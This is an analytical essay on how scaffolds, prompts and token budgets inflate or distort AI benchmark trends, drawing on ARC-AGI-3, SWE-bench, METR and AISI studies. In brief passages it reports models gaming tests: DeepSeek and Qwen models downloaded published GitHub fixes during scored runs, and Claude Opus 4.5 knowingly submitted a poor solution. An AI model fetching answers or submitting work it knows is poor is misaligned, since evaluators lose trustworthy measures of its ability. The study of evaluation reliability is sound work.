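ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. A model's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. Humans can complete all of the games, but every frontier model scored under 1% at launch.

ARC-AGI-3 initially used one standard scaffold for every company's models. It gave the model the current state of the game and any notes the model had chosen to write. This did not affect all models equally, because OpenAI trains its models to think in private messages that stay in the conversation, and the scaffold discarded those messages after every action. In long games, it also cut off the oldest part of the record. OpenAI argues in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that these two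 features helped explain why its model GPT-5.6 Sol struggled to learn over time.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold in July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 later scored 30.2%. OpenAI re-ran its model, keeping its private reasoning and summarizing old turns instead of cutting them, and reported 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared that with Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is unreliable even apart from the change in scaffold. OpenAI's title refers to a tripling, but 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%, which suggests that the two scores come from different sets of games. The choice of games can matter a good deal, since an earlier Claude model scored 4.9% on the easier public games and 1.5% on the private ones.

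François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted part of OpenAI's complaint. He ruled out scaffolds that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer could use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies might make comparisons unfair.

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the standard scaffold and with what it calls a provider adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning between turns and summarizes long conversations, much as OpenAI had done. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% on the standard scaffold, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% with the adapter, at a cost of $18,817. On the games that both setups solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

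ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, which affected the score much more with the standard scaffold than with the adapter. On the standard scaffold, the score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum, and turning reasoning off gave 35.2%, twice the score at low effort. With the adapter, every setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%.

The widely repeated scores were 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an improvement of 92 points in eight weeks. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard scaffold, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. On the standard scaffold, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That 55-point improvement is still larger than most benchmarks have ever recorded between two consecutive models from one company.

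ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, but the ARC-AGI-3 column on its *Results* page still runs from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 to 99.95% for GPT-6. A chart made from that column would mix the two setups.

By November, scores with the adapter had almost no room left to rise. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that it did so only with the special setup. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave the standard-scaffold scores in two posts that month: 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by nearly eight points on the standard scaffold and by a tenth of a point with the adapter. The ranking of the two companies also depends on the setup. Claude Fable 5.2 leads by almost nine points on the standard scaffold, but on the Results page it has 97.72%, presumably with its own adapter,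 and trails GPT-6.2 Astra by about two points.

### Headline gains and matched gains

The table's headline scores are the ones that drew attention when they were published. The matched scores come from the same conditions for both models, or the closest conditions on record. For FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-1 the match is only partial, because the released o3 may still have used far more compute than earlier models.

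| Benchmark and comparison | Headline scores | Matched scores | Headline gain (points) | Matched gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-J to Codex | 11.6% → 70.2% | 11.6% → 28.8% (one attempt) or 27.7% → 72.3% (100 attempts) | 59 | 17 or 45 |
| MATH, earlier models to Minerva | 6.9% → 50.3% | 8.8% → 33.6% (PaLM to Minerva, one answer) | 43 | 25 |
| MMLU, GPT-4 to Gemini Ultra | 86.4% → 90.04% | 86.4% → 83.7% (five examples) or 87.29% → 90.04% (32 answers) | 3.6 | −2.7 or 2.75 |
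| SWE-bench, Claude 2 to GPT-4 | 2% → 12% | 2% → 1% (file retrieval) | 10 | −1 |
| FrontierMath, earlier models to o3 | 2% → 25% | 2% → 10% (released o3) | 23 | 8 |
| ARC-AGI-1, GPT-4o to o3 | 5% → 87.5% | 5% → 53% (released o3, medium effort) | 82.5 | 48 |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 7.8% → 99.9% | 7.8% → 62.7% (standard scaffold) | 92 | 55 |

The matched gain is smaller than the published gain in every row, but the rows are not a random sample. These cases are famous partly because somebody noticed that the conditions didn't match. Scores that companies reported under unchanged conditions would show much smaller differences, so the average of these rows is not a valid correction for other trend lines.

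The size of the correction also depends on the kind of change. When the testers added attempts or votes, the newer model usually kept a clear lead. On SWE-bench, where they replaced a single reply with an agent, the whole gain came from the scaffold.

### What the authors left out

A reader needs four scores to separate the effect of a new model from the effect of new conditions: the old and new models, each under the old and new conditions. Only three of the comparisons have all four: GPT-J and Codex on HumanEval, PaLM and Minerva on GSM8K, and GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra on MMLU. For o3 on ARC-AGI-1, nobody has published what GPT-4o would score with 1,024 samples per puzzle. ARC Prize judged at the time that no amount of extra compute would have brought GPT-4 to o3's level. This is plausible given how low GPT-4's scores were, but it is not a measurement.

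The gaps in published scores are systematic, because the people who report a result choose the conditions and usually have a new model to present. They have good reason to look for the setup that suits it and little reason to spend the same effort on a competitor's model or their own old one. Google did run GPT-4 with 32 reasoned answers, which is more than most companies do for a competitor's model, but it had developed the procedure for Gemini. Readers can't tell whether a different procedure would have helped GPT-4 as much.

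Companies can change which scores they report even after publication. OpenAI altered five scores in its GPT-6 launch post within hours, according to TNW, which drew on reporting by *Fortune*. A draft for journalists had put GPT-6 Astra at 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the live post said 99.99%. The lower figure matches ARC Prize's result at maximum reasoning effort, and the higher one is close to its result at high effort. The score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, rose from 5.5% to 11.5% because the new figure used a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell for that model. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few points with the version of the model, the scaffold and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, said that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise one.

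Cost can deter independent testers from re-running older models when a prompt changes. On June 1, 2026, with the release of Claude Opus 4.8, ARC Prize changed the standard prompt for ARC-AGI-3. Under the original wording, GPT and Gemini models had replied with an action and no reasoning, so they carried no notes from one turn to the next. The new prompt stated explicitly that the game would carry their text forward. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the organization would not re-test the six models it had already run because doing so would cost about $40,000. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% that spring, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* puts Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. The scores of the earliest GPT and Gemini models on the chart therefore come from a prompt that ARC Prize had found to hold them back, and nobody has measured by how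 much.

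## Experiments that change only the scaffold

Most of the well-known published comparisons changed the scaffold or other test conditions along with the model. When one model is run on the same tasks in several scaffolds, any difference in score comes from the scaffold or from chance. Researchers ran many such experiments in 2025 and 2026. Some found no difference between scaffolds, and others found gaps of more than 30 points.

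### Three similar models in three scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues ran three models from spring 2026 with three different scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of 500 SWE-bench problems, with a limit of 50 steps per task. The minimal scaffold kept the whole record of past steps, described every tool at length and never retried a failed command. The improved one summarized older steps, showed the model only the relevant tools and retried after temporary errors. The full one also had the model check its work at each step and could return to an earlier state when a run went wrong. Each score is the average of two runs.

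| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Gain from minimal to full (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52% | 59% | 60.5% | 8.5 |
| Best model minus worst (points) | 3 | 2.5 | 5 | |

Changing the scaffold moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, compared with 2.5 to 5 points for changing the model. Every model used fewer tokens in the better scaffolds than in the minimal one, and GPT-5.4 used about half as many. Dollar cost fell for GPT-5.4 but rose for GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. In the minimal scaffold, models often reached a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of relevant facts in the long record or broke another part of the program.

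Zhang and colleagues summarize the grid by comparing the variance across scaffolds with the variance across models. The variance of each model's scores across the three scaffolds is 29.6 for GLM-5.1, 12.2 for GPT-5.4 and 13.7 for Kimi K2.6, an average of 18.5. The variance of the three models' scores within each scaffold averages 2.4, which gives a ratio of 7.8. In points, the average spread is 10 across scaffolds and 3.5 across models, a ratio of about 3. The variance ratio is larger because variance uses squared differences.

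Both of these averages include the interaction between model and scaffold, or how well a particular pair fits. In a full split of the grid's variance, the scaffold accounts for 88%, the model for 3% and the interaction for just under 10%. (*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison on medical tasks, adds a fourth part for variation between repeated runs.) The scaffold's 88% reflects a gain that all three models shared. Such a gain changes the slope of a trend line only if testers switch scaffolds along the way, whereas the interaction can change it even if they use the same scaffold throughout.

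Two models changed order between two scaffolds in six of the nine possible comparisons. Three of these reversals depend on a gap of half a point, or one extra task solved in one of the two runs. In the improved scaffold, for example, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 tied in the first run, and Kimi K2.6 led by one task in the second.

The ratio of 7.8 provides little information about gaps between generations of models, because Zhang and colleagues chose the three models for their nearly equal ratings on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). They limit their claim to long tasks and comparable models. If the grid also contained an older model that scored 30 points lower in every scaffold, the average variance between models would rise from 2.4 to about 170, and the ratio would fall from 7.8 to about 0.1.

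In comparisons with a wider range of models, the choice of model affects scores more than the choice of scaffold. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fits one statistical model to the scores of eight language models and four scaffolds on many benchmarks. The best and worst language models differ by 45 points, and the best and worst scaffolds by 9. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a similar result from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, where scores spanned 16.8 points across twelve models in one scaffold and 4.9 points across five scaffolds with one model.

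### Gaps of 10 to 48 points

The largest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public project that runs many models on nine agent benchmarks. On one of these, the 50-task SWE-bench Verified Mini, Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in HAL's generalist scaffold. GPT-5 at medium effort solved 46% in SWE-agent and 12% in the generalist scaffold, where OpenAI's o4-mini also scored nearly 48 points lower.

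These gaps are too large to be chance, even with only 50 tasks, but they come from few models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of HAL's records, lists 24 models but only 26 pairings of model and scaffold on this benchmark, so almost every model ran in just one of the two scaffolds.

On the full SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. That 9.5-point gap is about twice the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in the standard scaffold. The SWE-bench Pro scores deserve less weight than Epoch AI's because Zhang and colleagues took them from a leaderboard published by a vendor,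 Morph.

METR's formula can be used to estimate roughly how such gaps would affect a time horizon. For an agent with a slope β of 0.86, raising the success rate on tasks of a given length from 50% to 60% corresponds to a horizon 1.6 times as long, and raising it from 50% to 65% corresponds to one twice as long. If testers used the better scaffold only for the newest model, a 15-point gain would therefore add about one doubling to the measured growth. As calculated earlier, this would make a doubling time measured over two years wrong by about a fifth.

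### Where a new scaffold changed little

In February 2026, METR published a test of whether its own general-purpose scaffolds were limiting models' performance. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in METR's plain ReAct loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex (OpenAI's coding product) and in METR's Triframe. Anthropic and OpenAI had optimized their products for their own models, while METR had not tuned its scaffolds to any one company's models.

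METR compared the resulting time horizons using a bootstrap, which randomly resamples the data many times and repeats the calculation on each sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not shown major gains from the companies' scaffolds either.

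The METR researcher considered whether the commercial products needed more tokens, since Claude Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code were still rising near its limit of 8 million tokens per task. Its preliminary time horizon barely changed when the limit was 32 million. Judging from the transcripts, the problem was instead that companies design these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once identified its solution as poor at the last step of a four-step plan and submitted it anyway.

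The result does not rule out a moderate difference. METR's adapted versions of the products were still rough, and the researcher thought that small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, might improve them. GPT-5-Codex might also work much better in Codex than GPT-5 does, although the researcher doubted that it would more than double the horizon. A gain just short of a doubling would still matter for a two-year trend. METR's preliminary measurements also suggested that Claude Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe.

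Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds and repeated many of the runs exactly to see how much results vary when nothing is changed. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single command-line tool and almost no instructions. The other two, Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, add file-editing tools, long instructions and automatic summaries of the run so far. Repeating a run typically changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%.

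Scores moved less than individual outcomes because gains and losses mostly canceled out. Averaged over the seven models, no scaffold beat another on the hard tasks by more than chance would explain. Four of the models also attempted 445 easier tasks, where Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This is stronger evidence than METR's because the interval excludes an average difference of two points or more between the two scaffolds.

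Liu and Han also show how a single run can mislead. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. With 45 tasks, this kind of test would detect a true 13-point difference only about half the time.

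### Why the results disagree

The large gaps mostly come from comparisons in which one scaffold was a poor fit for the tasks. HAL's generalist scaffold has to work on many benchmarks, while SWE-agent specializes in software repair. A poor connection between a scaffold and a benchmark can also produce a large gap. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that links it to the benchmark) and 73.4% with the full one. By contrast, METR compared two commercial products against two scaffolds that already worked well, and Liu and Han compared three scaffolds that many people use for real work.

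A scaffold's step limit also affects scores. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which had a limit of 50 steps, GPT-5.4 solved 63.5% of the tasks in the best scaffold. Liu and Han's weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved about 67% of almost the whole benchmark in mini-SWE-agent, with a much higher limit. The two sets of tasks have a similar mix of difficulty, so the 50-step limit probably held GPT-5.4 back. On the hardest tasks, one of Liu and Han's models averaged 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent. A scaffold that saves steps helps a great deal when the limit is 50 but much less when it is generous.

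One of the few large differences Liu and Han found also came from a limit, this time on the length of a single reply. On the 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. When a reply hit the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, while OpenCode ended the attempt. OpenCode ended 34 attempts this way, and 33 of them failed. Raising the maximum appeared to help, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

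The type of task matters too, as Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, shows. He built four versions of an agent on top of Codex and tested them on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. The plain agent received the game's description and general tools. The second version differed by one instruction, which told the model to stop and report when it was unsure. A script then simply told it to carry on. The third added a script that restarted the level after a lost game. The fourth was a specialist for ARC-AGI-3 that sorted observations by level and attempt and required the model to keep a written account of how the game worked. None of them gave the model extra information about the rules. These are the average scores, with the reasoning effort that Rodionov set:

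| Agent | GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50.5% | 70.8% | 89.6% |
| Stops and reports | 52.4% | 77.3% | 91.0% |
| Also restarts by script | 61.4% | 84.6% | 93.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3 specialist | 71.1% | 92.2% | 97.9% |

On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, Rodionov compared only the first two versions. The extra instruction changed scores by −1.5 to +2.3 points, with no consistent direction. This fits the other results, because a coding model can already organize work on a computer but needs more help from the scaffold in an unfamiliar game.

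The better agents also used more compute on ARC-AGI-3. For every model and effort setting, the four agents ranked in the same order by cost as by score. The specialist cost four times as much as the plain agent with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort and 1.7 times as much with GPT-5.6 Sol. Rodionov therefore can't separate the effects of better procedures and more thinking, and some of the increased cost may come from an agent surviving long enough to play more levels. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 gained 8.5 points in the best scaffold while using fewer tokens and costing less, so extra compute can't explain every scaffold gain.

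Tuning can make a scaffold look better than it would on new tasks or with other models. Epoch AI warns that customizing the scaffold for each model risks optimizing for the test. Zhang and colleagues cite a scaffold from the software company LangChain that raised a model's Terminal-Bench score from 52.8% to 66.5% but did worse with a different model. Developers can also fit a model to a scaffold by training the model inside it. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's records lost up to 29 points in another, while the untuned models' scores varied far less.

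A scaffold can also give the model access to the answers. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. In a test without that precaution, a scaffold with better web tools could score higher for reasons unrelated to programming.

### How well models and scaffolds combine

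If a scaffold helped every model equally, testers could subtract its effect from any score. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tested a model of this kind. They give each language model an ability θ_m, each scaffold an ability θ_s and each task a difficulty β_j, and predict success from the sum:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_m + \theta_s - \beta_j)$$

This formula has no term for particular pairings of scaffold and language model, so a better scaffold multiplies the odds of success by the same factor for every model. As explained earlier, such a uniform gain leaves the doubling time unchanged if METR's curves have the same slope for all agents.

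Ge and colleagues then used the formula to predict results for pairings they had left out of the data. They measured accuracy as the chance that the formula gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. On SWE-bench Verified, the formula scored 93.0%, compared with 94.9% for a version fitted to all the results and 85.2% for predictions based only on each task's average success rate. The formula did about as well on Terminal-Bench.

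This is good evidence that adding the two abilities works as an approximation, but weaker evidence that pairings don't matter, because much of the accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard. Ge and colleagues caution that the separation may stop working as companies train models alongside their own scaffolds. Liu and Han report that *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, the planned comparison on general assistant tasks, has since found a significant interaction.

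Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of the same models, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement). The estimates for HAL's benchmarks range from 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, to 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results. These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and the 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web extends from almost 0 to 0.58. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10, because more tasks can't average out the effect of having so few scaffolds.

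*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) has the largest grid of models and scaffolds among these studies. It ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks, once per combination, and gave partial credit. No scaffold was best for all ten models. Nine of the models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best scaffold than in their worst. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, because the model scored between 58 and 65 in five scaffolds but only 34 and 26 in the other two.

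Yao and colleagues also tested whether matching scaffolds to models improves scores. They picked the best scaffold for each model on some of the tasks and scored those choices on the rest. Compared with using one scaffold for every model, this changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points, but raised the share of tasks with full marks by about 2.6 points. Most of the apparent benefits of matching were therefore too small or unreliable to be useful for raising the average score on new tasks.

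Some pairings of model and scaffold do make a large difference. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared a Claude model and a GPT model on 63 hard Terminal-Bench tasks. Claude won in the open-source scaffold OpenHands but lost in three others, by as much as 30 points in one called PI. Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code, was best for Claude on two of the paper's three benchmarks, while OpenAI's Codex was never best for GPT. The result often depended on whether the scaffold returned an error message that the model could use to correct itself.

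### Successive models in the same scaffolds

Only experiments that include both older and newer models can show directly whether the choice of scaffold changes the slope of a trend. Three of the studies tested successive models in the same set of scaffolds: Rodionov's, Liu and Han's (which includes two generations of Qwen and DeepSeek models), and *scBench-Long* (2026), a benchmark of 21 long tasks in single-cell biology with three attempts at each. The table gives the gain in points from the older model to the newer one, in the scaffolds where it was smallest and largest.

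| Older and newer model | Tasks | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol (Rodionov) | 25 games | 20 (plain agent) | 25 (agent that stops and reports) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to Qwen3.8-27B (Liu and Han) | 445 software tasks | 3.5 (OpenCode) | 8.5 (Claude Code) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (Liu and Han) | 45 hard software tasks | −3 (mini-SWE-agent) | 18 (OpenCode) |
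| Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 (*scBench-Long*) | 21 biology tasks | 11 (PI) | 17 (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 (*scBench-Long*) | 21 biology tasks | 6 (PI) | 13 (Codex) |

The newer model scored higher in every scaffold except in the DeepSeek comparison, but in three of the five rows the largest gain was at least twice the smallest. The Qwen row has the most tasks, and the cut-off replies in OpenCode explain much of its difference between scaffolds. The DeepSeek and biology rows have so few tasks that chance could explain much of the variation. On the biology tasks, for instance, GPT-5.4 passed 2 of 63 attempts in Codex and 6 in PI, while GPT-5.5 passed 10 in each.

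All five pairs date from 2026, and the models in each pair are only months apart, while a trend line covers years. Over a long series, scaffold effects that favor newer models in some cases and older models in others would largely cancel out. Scaffolds would change the slope of a trend only if they consistently helped newer models more than older ones, or the reverse.

Tests by Epoch AI and by Yao and colleagues suggest that weaker models depend more on the scaffold. In Yao and colleagues' study, scores varied less across the seven scaffolds for models with higher averages (rank correlation −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B). The highest average score was about 73, so a ceiling doesn't explain the pattern. But the models were all in use at the same time, and the weaker ones were mostly smaller or cheaper, not older. The pattern was also weaker when only full marks counted. The full-mark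 rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, varied by 9 points across scaffolds.

Rodionov's results can support either answer, depending on whether the specialist agent's advantage is measured in points or in odds. The specialist led the plain agent by 21 points with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort. The lead shrank to 8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, where the plain agent had only 10 points left to gain. Measured in odds, as in METR's formula, the advantage grew with the stronger model, from a factor of 2.4 with GPT-5.5 to about 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol at both settings. This calculation treats the scores as success rates, although they also reward using fewer actions. In *scBench-Long*, the company's own scaffold helped the newest Claude model more than the older ones, which also goes against the idea that stronger models need less help.

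Scaffolds have also changed over the years, and better ones could add to a trend even if they helped all models equally. For recent coding products, the gains appear small. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hard tasks in a version of Claude Code from a year earlier, and its result was within one task of its result in the current version. They also cite a study that tested a fixed model in 35 successive releases of one scaffold and found no significant improvement, while token use nearly doubled. These comparisons do not include the scaffolds of 2023 and 2024, when the change from a single reply to a working agent raised GPT-4's score on SWE-bench from about 1% to 12%.

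*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* includes two experiments with models about two years apart. One ran GPT-4o, from 2024, and two newer Claude models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Switching scaffolds changed a model's success rate by up to 27 points. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a scaffold where models only took actions and came last in one where they also wrote out their reasoning. Each combination of model and scaffold was tested on 15 tasks, attempted once each, so chance alone could cause differences of that size.

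The other experiment used the data-fetching benchmark whose scaffold performed nearly every step for the model. With that scaffold, all seven models tested, from GPT-4o mini to Claude Fable 5, submitted identical, fully correct data on a task that required removing duplicate records. The researchers then made the models handle retries, duplicates and submission themselves. Claude Fable 5 and three other recent models still got everything right, while GPT-4o's average score fell to 0.4 out of 1 and GPT-4o mini's fell to zero. Scores from the original scaffold would show no progress between 2024 and 2026, while scores from the bare one would show a rise from 0.4 to 1.

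## Experiments that change only the test-time compute

Rodionov's better scaffolds also used more compute, which mixed the two effects. Other experiments keep the model and the scaffold fixed and change only how many tokens the model may read and write on each task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run several large ones. On its cybersecurity tasks, bigger token budgets raised scores a lot, especially for the newest models. METR, which tests models mainly on software tasks, found that the models it examined would have gained little from more tokens.

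### When a token budget binds

A token budget binds if the model would solve more tasks with more tokens. Suppose a tester allows 1 million tokens per task. If every run ends with an answer, right or wrong, before 300,000 tokens, the budget doesn't bind. If the scaffold cuts off a fifth of the runs while the model is still making progress, the budget probably binds, and the score is a lower bound on what the model could score with more tokens.

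Testers don't need a separate test for every budget. They can run the model once with a large budget and work out what it would have scored with a smaller one. For each run i, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI record the final score s_i and the number of tokens κ_i that the model had used when it first reached that score. The run's score at a budget of t tokens is then

$$S_i(t) = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } \kappa_i \le t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

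and the average over all runs gives a curve of score against budget. If 40 of 100 runs succeed within 1 million tokens and another 15 need between 1 million and 10 million, the curve passes through 40% at 1 million and 55% at 10 million. METR draws its curves in much the same way, counting every run that is unfinished at a given number of tokens as a failure. The budget binds where the curve is still rising.

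A curve made from shortened runs can differ from one made by running a separate test at each limit. A model that knows it has only 1 million tokens may hurry to submit something before they run out, but a model with 10 million has no reason to submit that early. METR (2026) notes that the two methods are comparable only if a run doesn't depend on what the model expects to happen later, and that the size of the effect is unknown. The effect is visible in METR's own curves, where some models' scores jump near the end of the budget because the scaffold reminds them to submit. Curves from shortened runs may therefore understate scores at small budgets and exaggerate the gain from larger ones.

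A flat curve can mislead too, because something other than the budget may have ended the runs. McFadyen and colleagues' scaffold stopped a run when a second language model judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent. When the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, the scaffold stopped 31% of SWE-bench Pro runs for repetition, while 0.3% ran out of tokens, compared with 13% on Terminal-Bench. More tokens would not have helped the repetitive runs, but a scaffold that pushed the model to try something new might have.

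Readers of published scores usually can't check how much test-time compute was used. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that report results on the benchmarks in their study, and 42 gave no token budget.

### Gains on seven benchmarks

The main part of the study compares three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026. The six models ran in the same simple scaffold on five benchmarks: FrontierMath, the software tests Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions from many subjects, and HealthBench marks answers to medical queries against criteria written by doctors. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without.

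McFadyen and colleagues also reused data from two AISI cybersecurity tests, which brings the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks. The Cyber CTFs are 71 short exercises in which the model must find a hidden piece of text. The Last Ones is one long exercise, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network.

Every run combined three changes to the usual conditions: a much larger token budget, compaction and repeated submissions. The researchers could measure the effects of tokens and submissions by looking at earlier points in each run, but they could not isolate the effect of compaction because every run used it.

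The table gives the average gain from raising the token budget from the top of the usual range to the level used in this study. The last column converts this to the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, assuming that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
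| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench's gain looks negligible only because its budget hardly changed. All six models were still improving when they reached 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, a budget 600 times the usual one added almost nothing, because every model had levelled off within 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems, each worth eight points, and it differed between models by almost as much as the average gain.

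AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post that summarises this work, gives larger figures. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks, and larger budgets improved it by about 22% on mathematical and academic questions. The post doesn't specify whether these are relative gains or percentage points, but they seem to be relative, judging by the paper's results. On FrontierMath, the models averaged about 51% with 1 million tokens and 62.5% with 10 million, a gain of 12 points, or 23% in relative terms. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added only 12 points on average, so the last part of that increase can't have added 22.

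If the software figure is also relative, it corresponds to about 13 percentage points, since the models averaged about 66% on the two benchmarks at the largest budgets. Most of those points are gained at budgets well below the top of the usual range. A tester who allowed 1 million tokens on software tasks would miss all 13 points, while one who allowed the largest usual budget would miss about one.

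### Longer runs and extra attempts

A larger budget changes the slope of a trend only if some model generations gain more from it than others. McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast each model's score rose with tokens once the model had begun to solve tasks. They compared that rate with release date using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if every newer model gains faster than every older one and 0 if there is no pattern. The correlation was 0.94 on the Cyber CTFs and 0.6 on both Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath. With six models, 0.6 means that the newer model gained faster in 12 of the 15 pairs. The correlation was weak on SWE-bench Pro (0.2) and near zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

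Newer models clearly gained more from extra tokens on three of the six benchmarks with enough tasks to tell. On Humanity's Last Exam, scores depend heavily on the token budget, but old and new models gained at similar rates, so a small budget would put the trend line too low without changing its slope much.

The study divides progress between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs to solve them. Reach and efficiency have opposite effects under a fixed budget.

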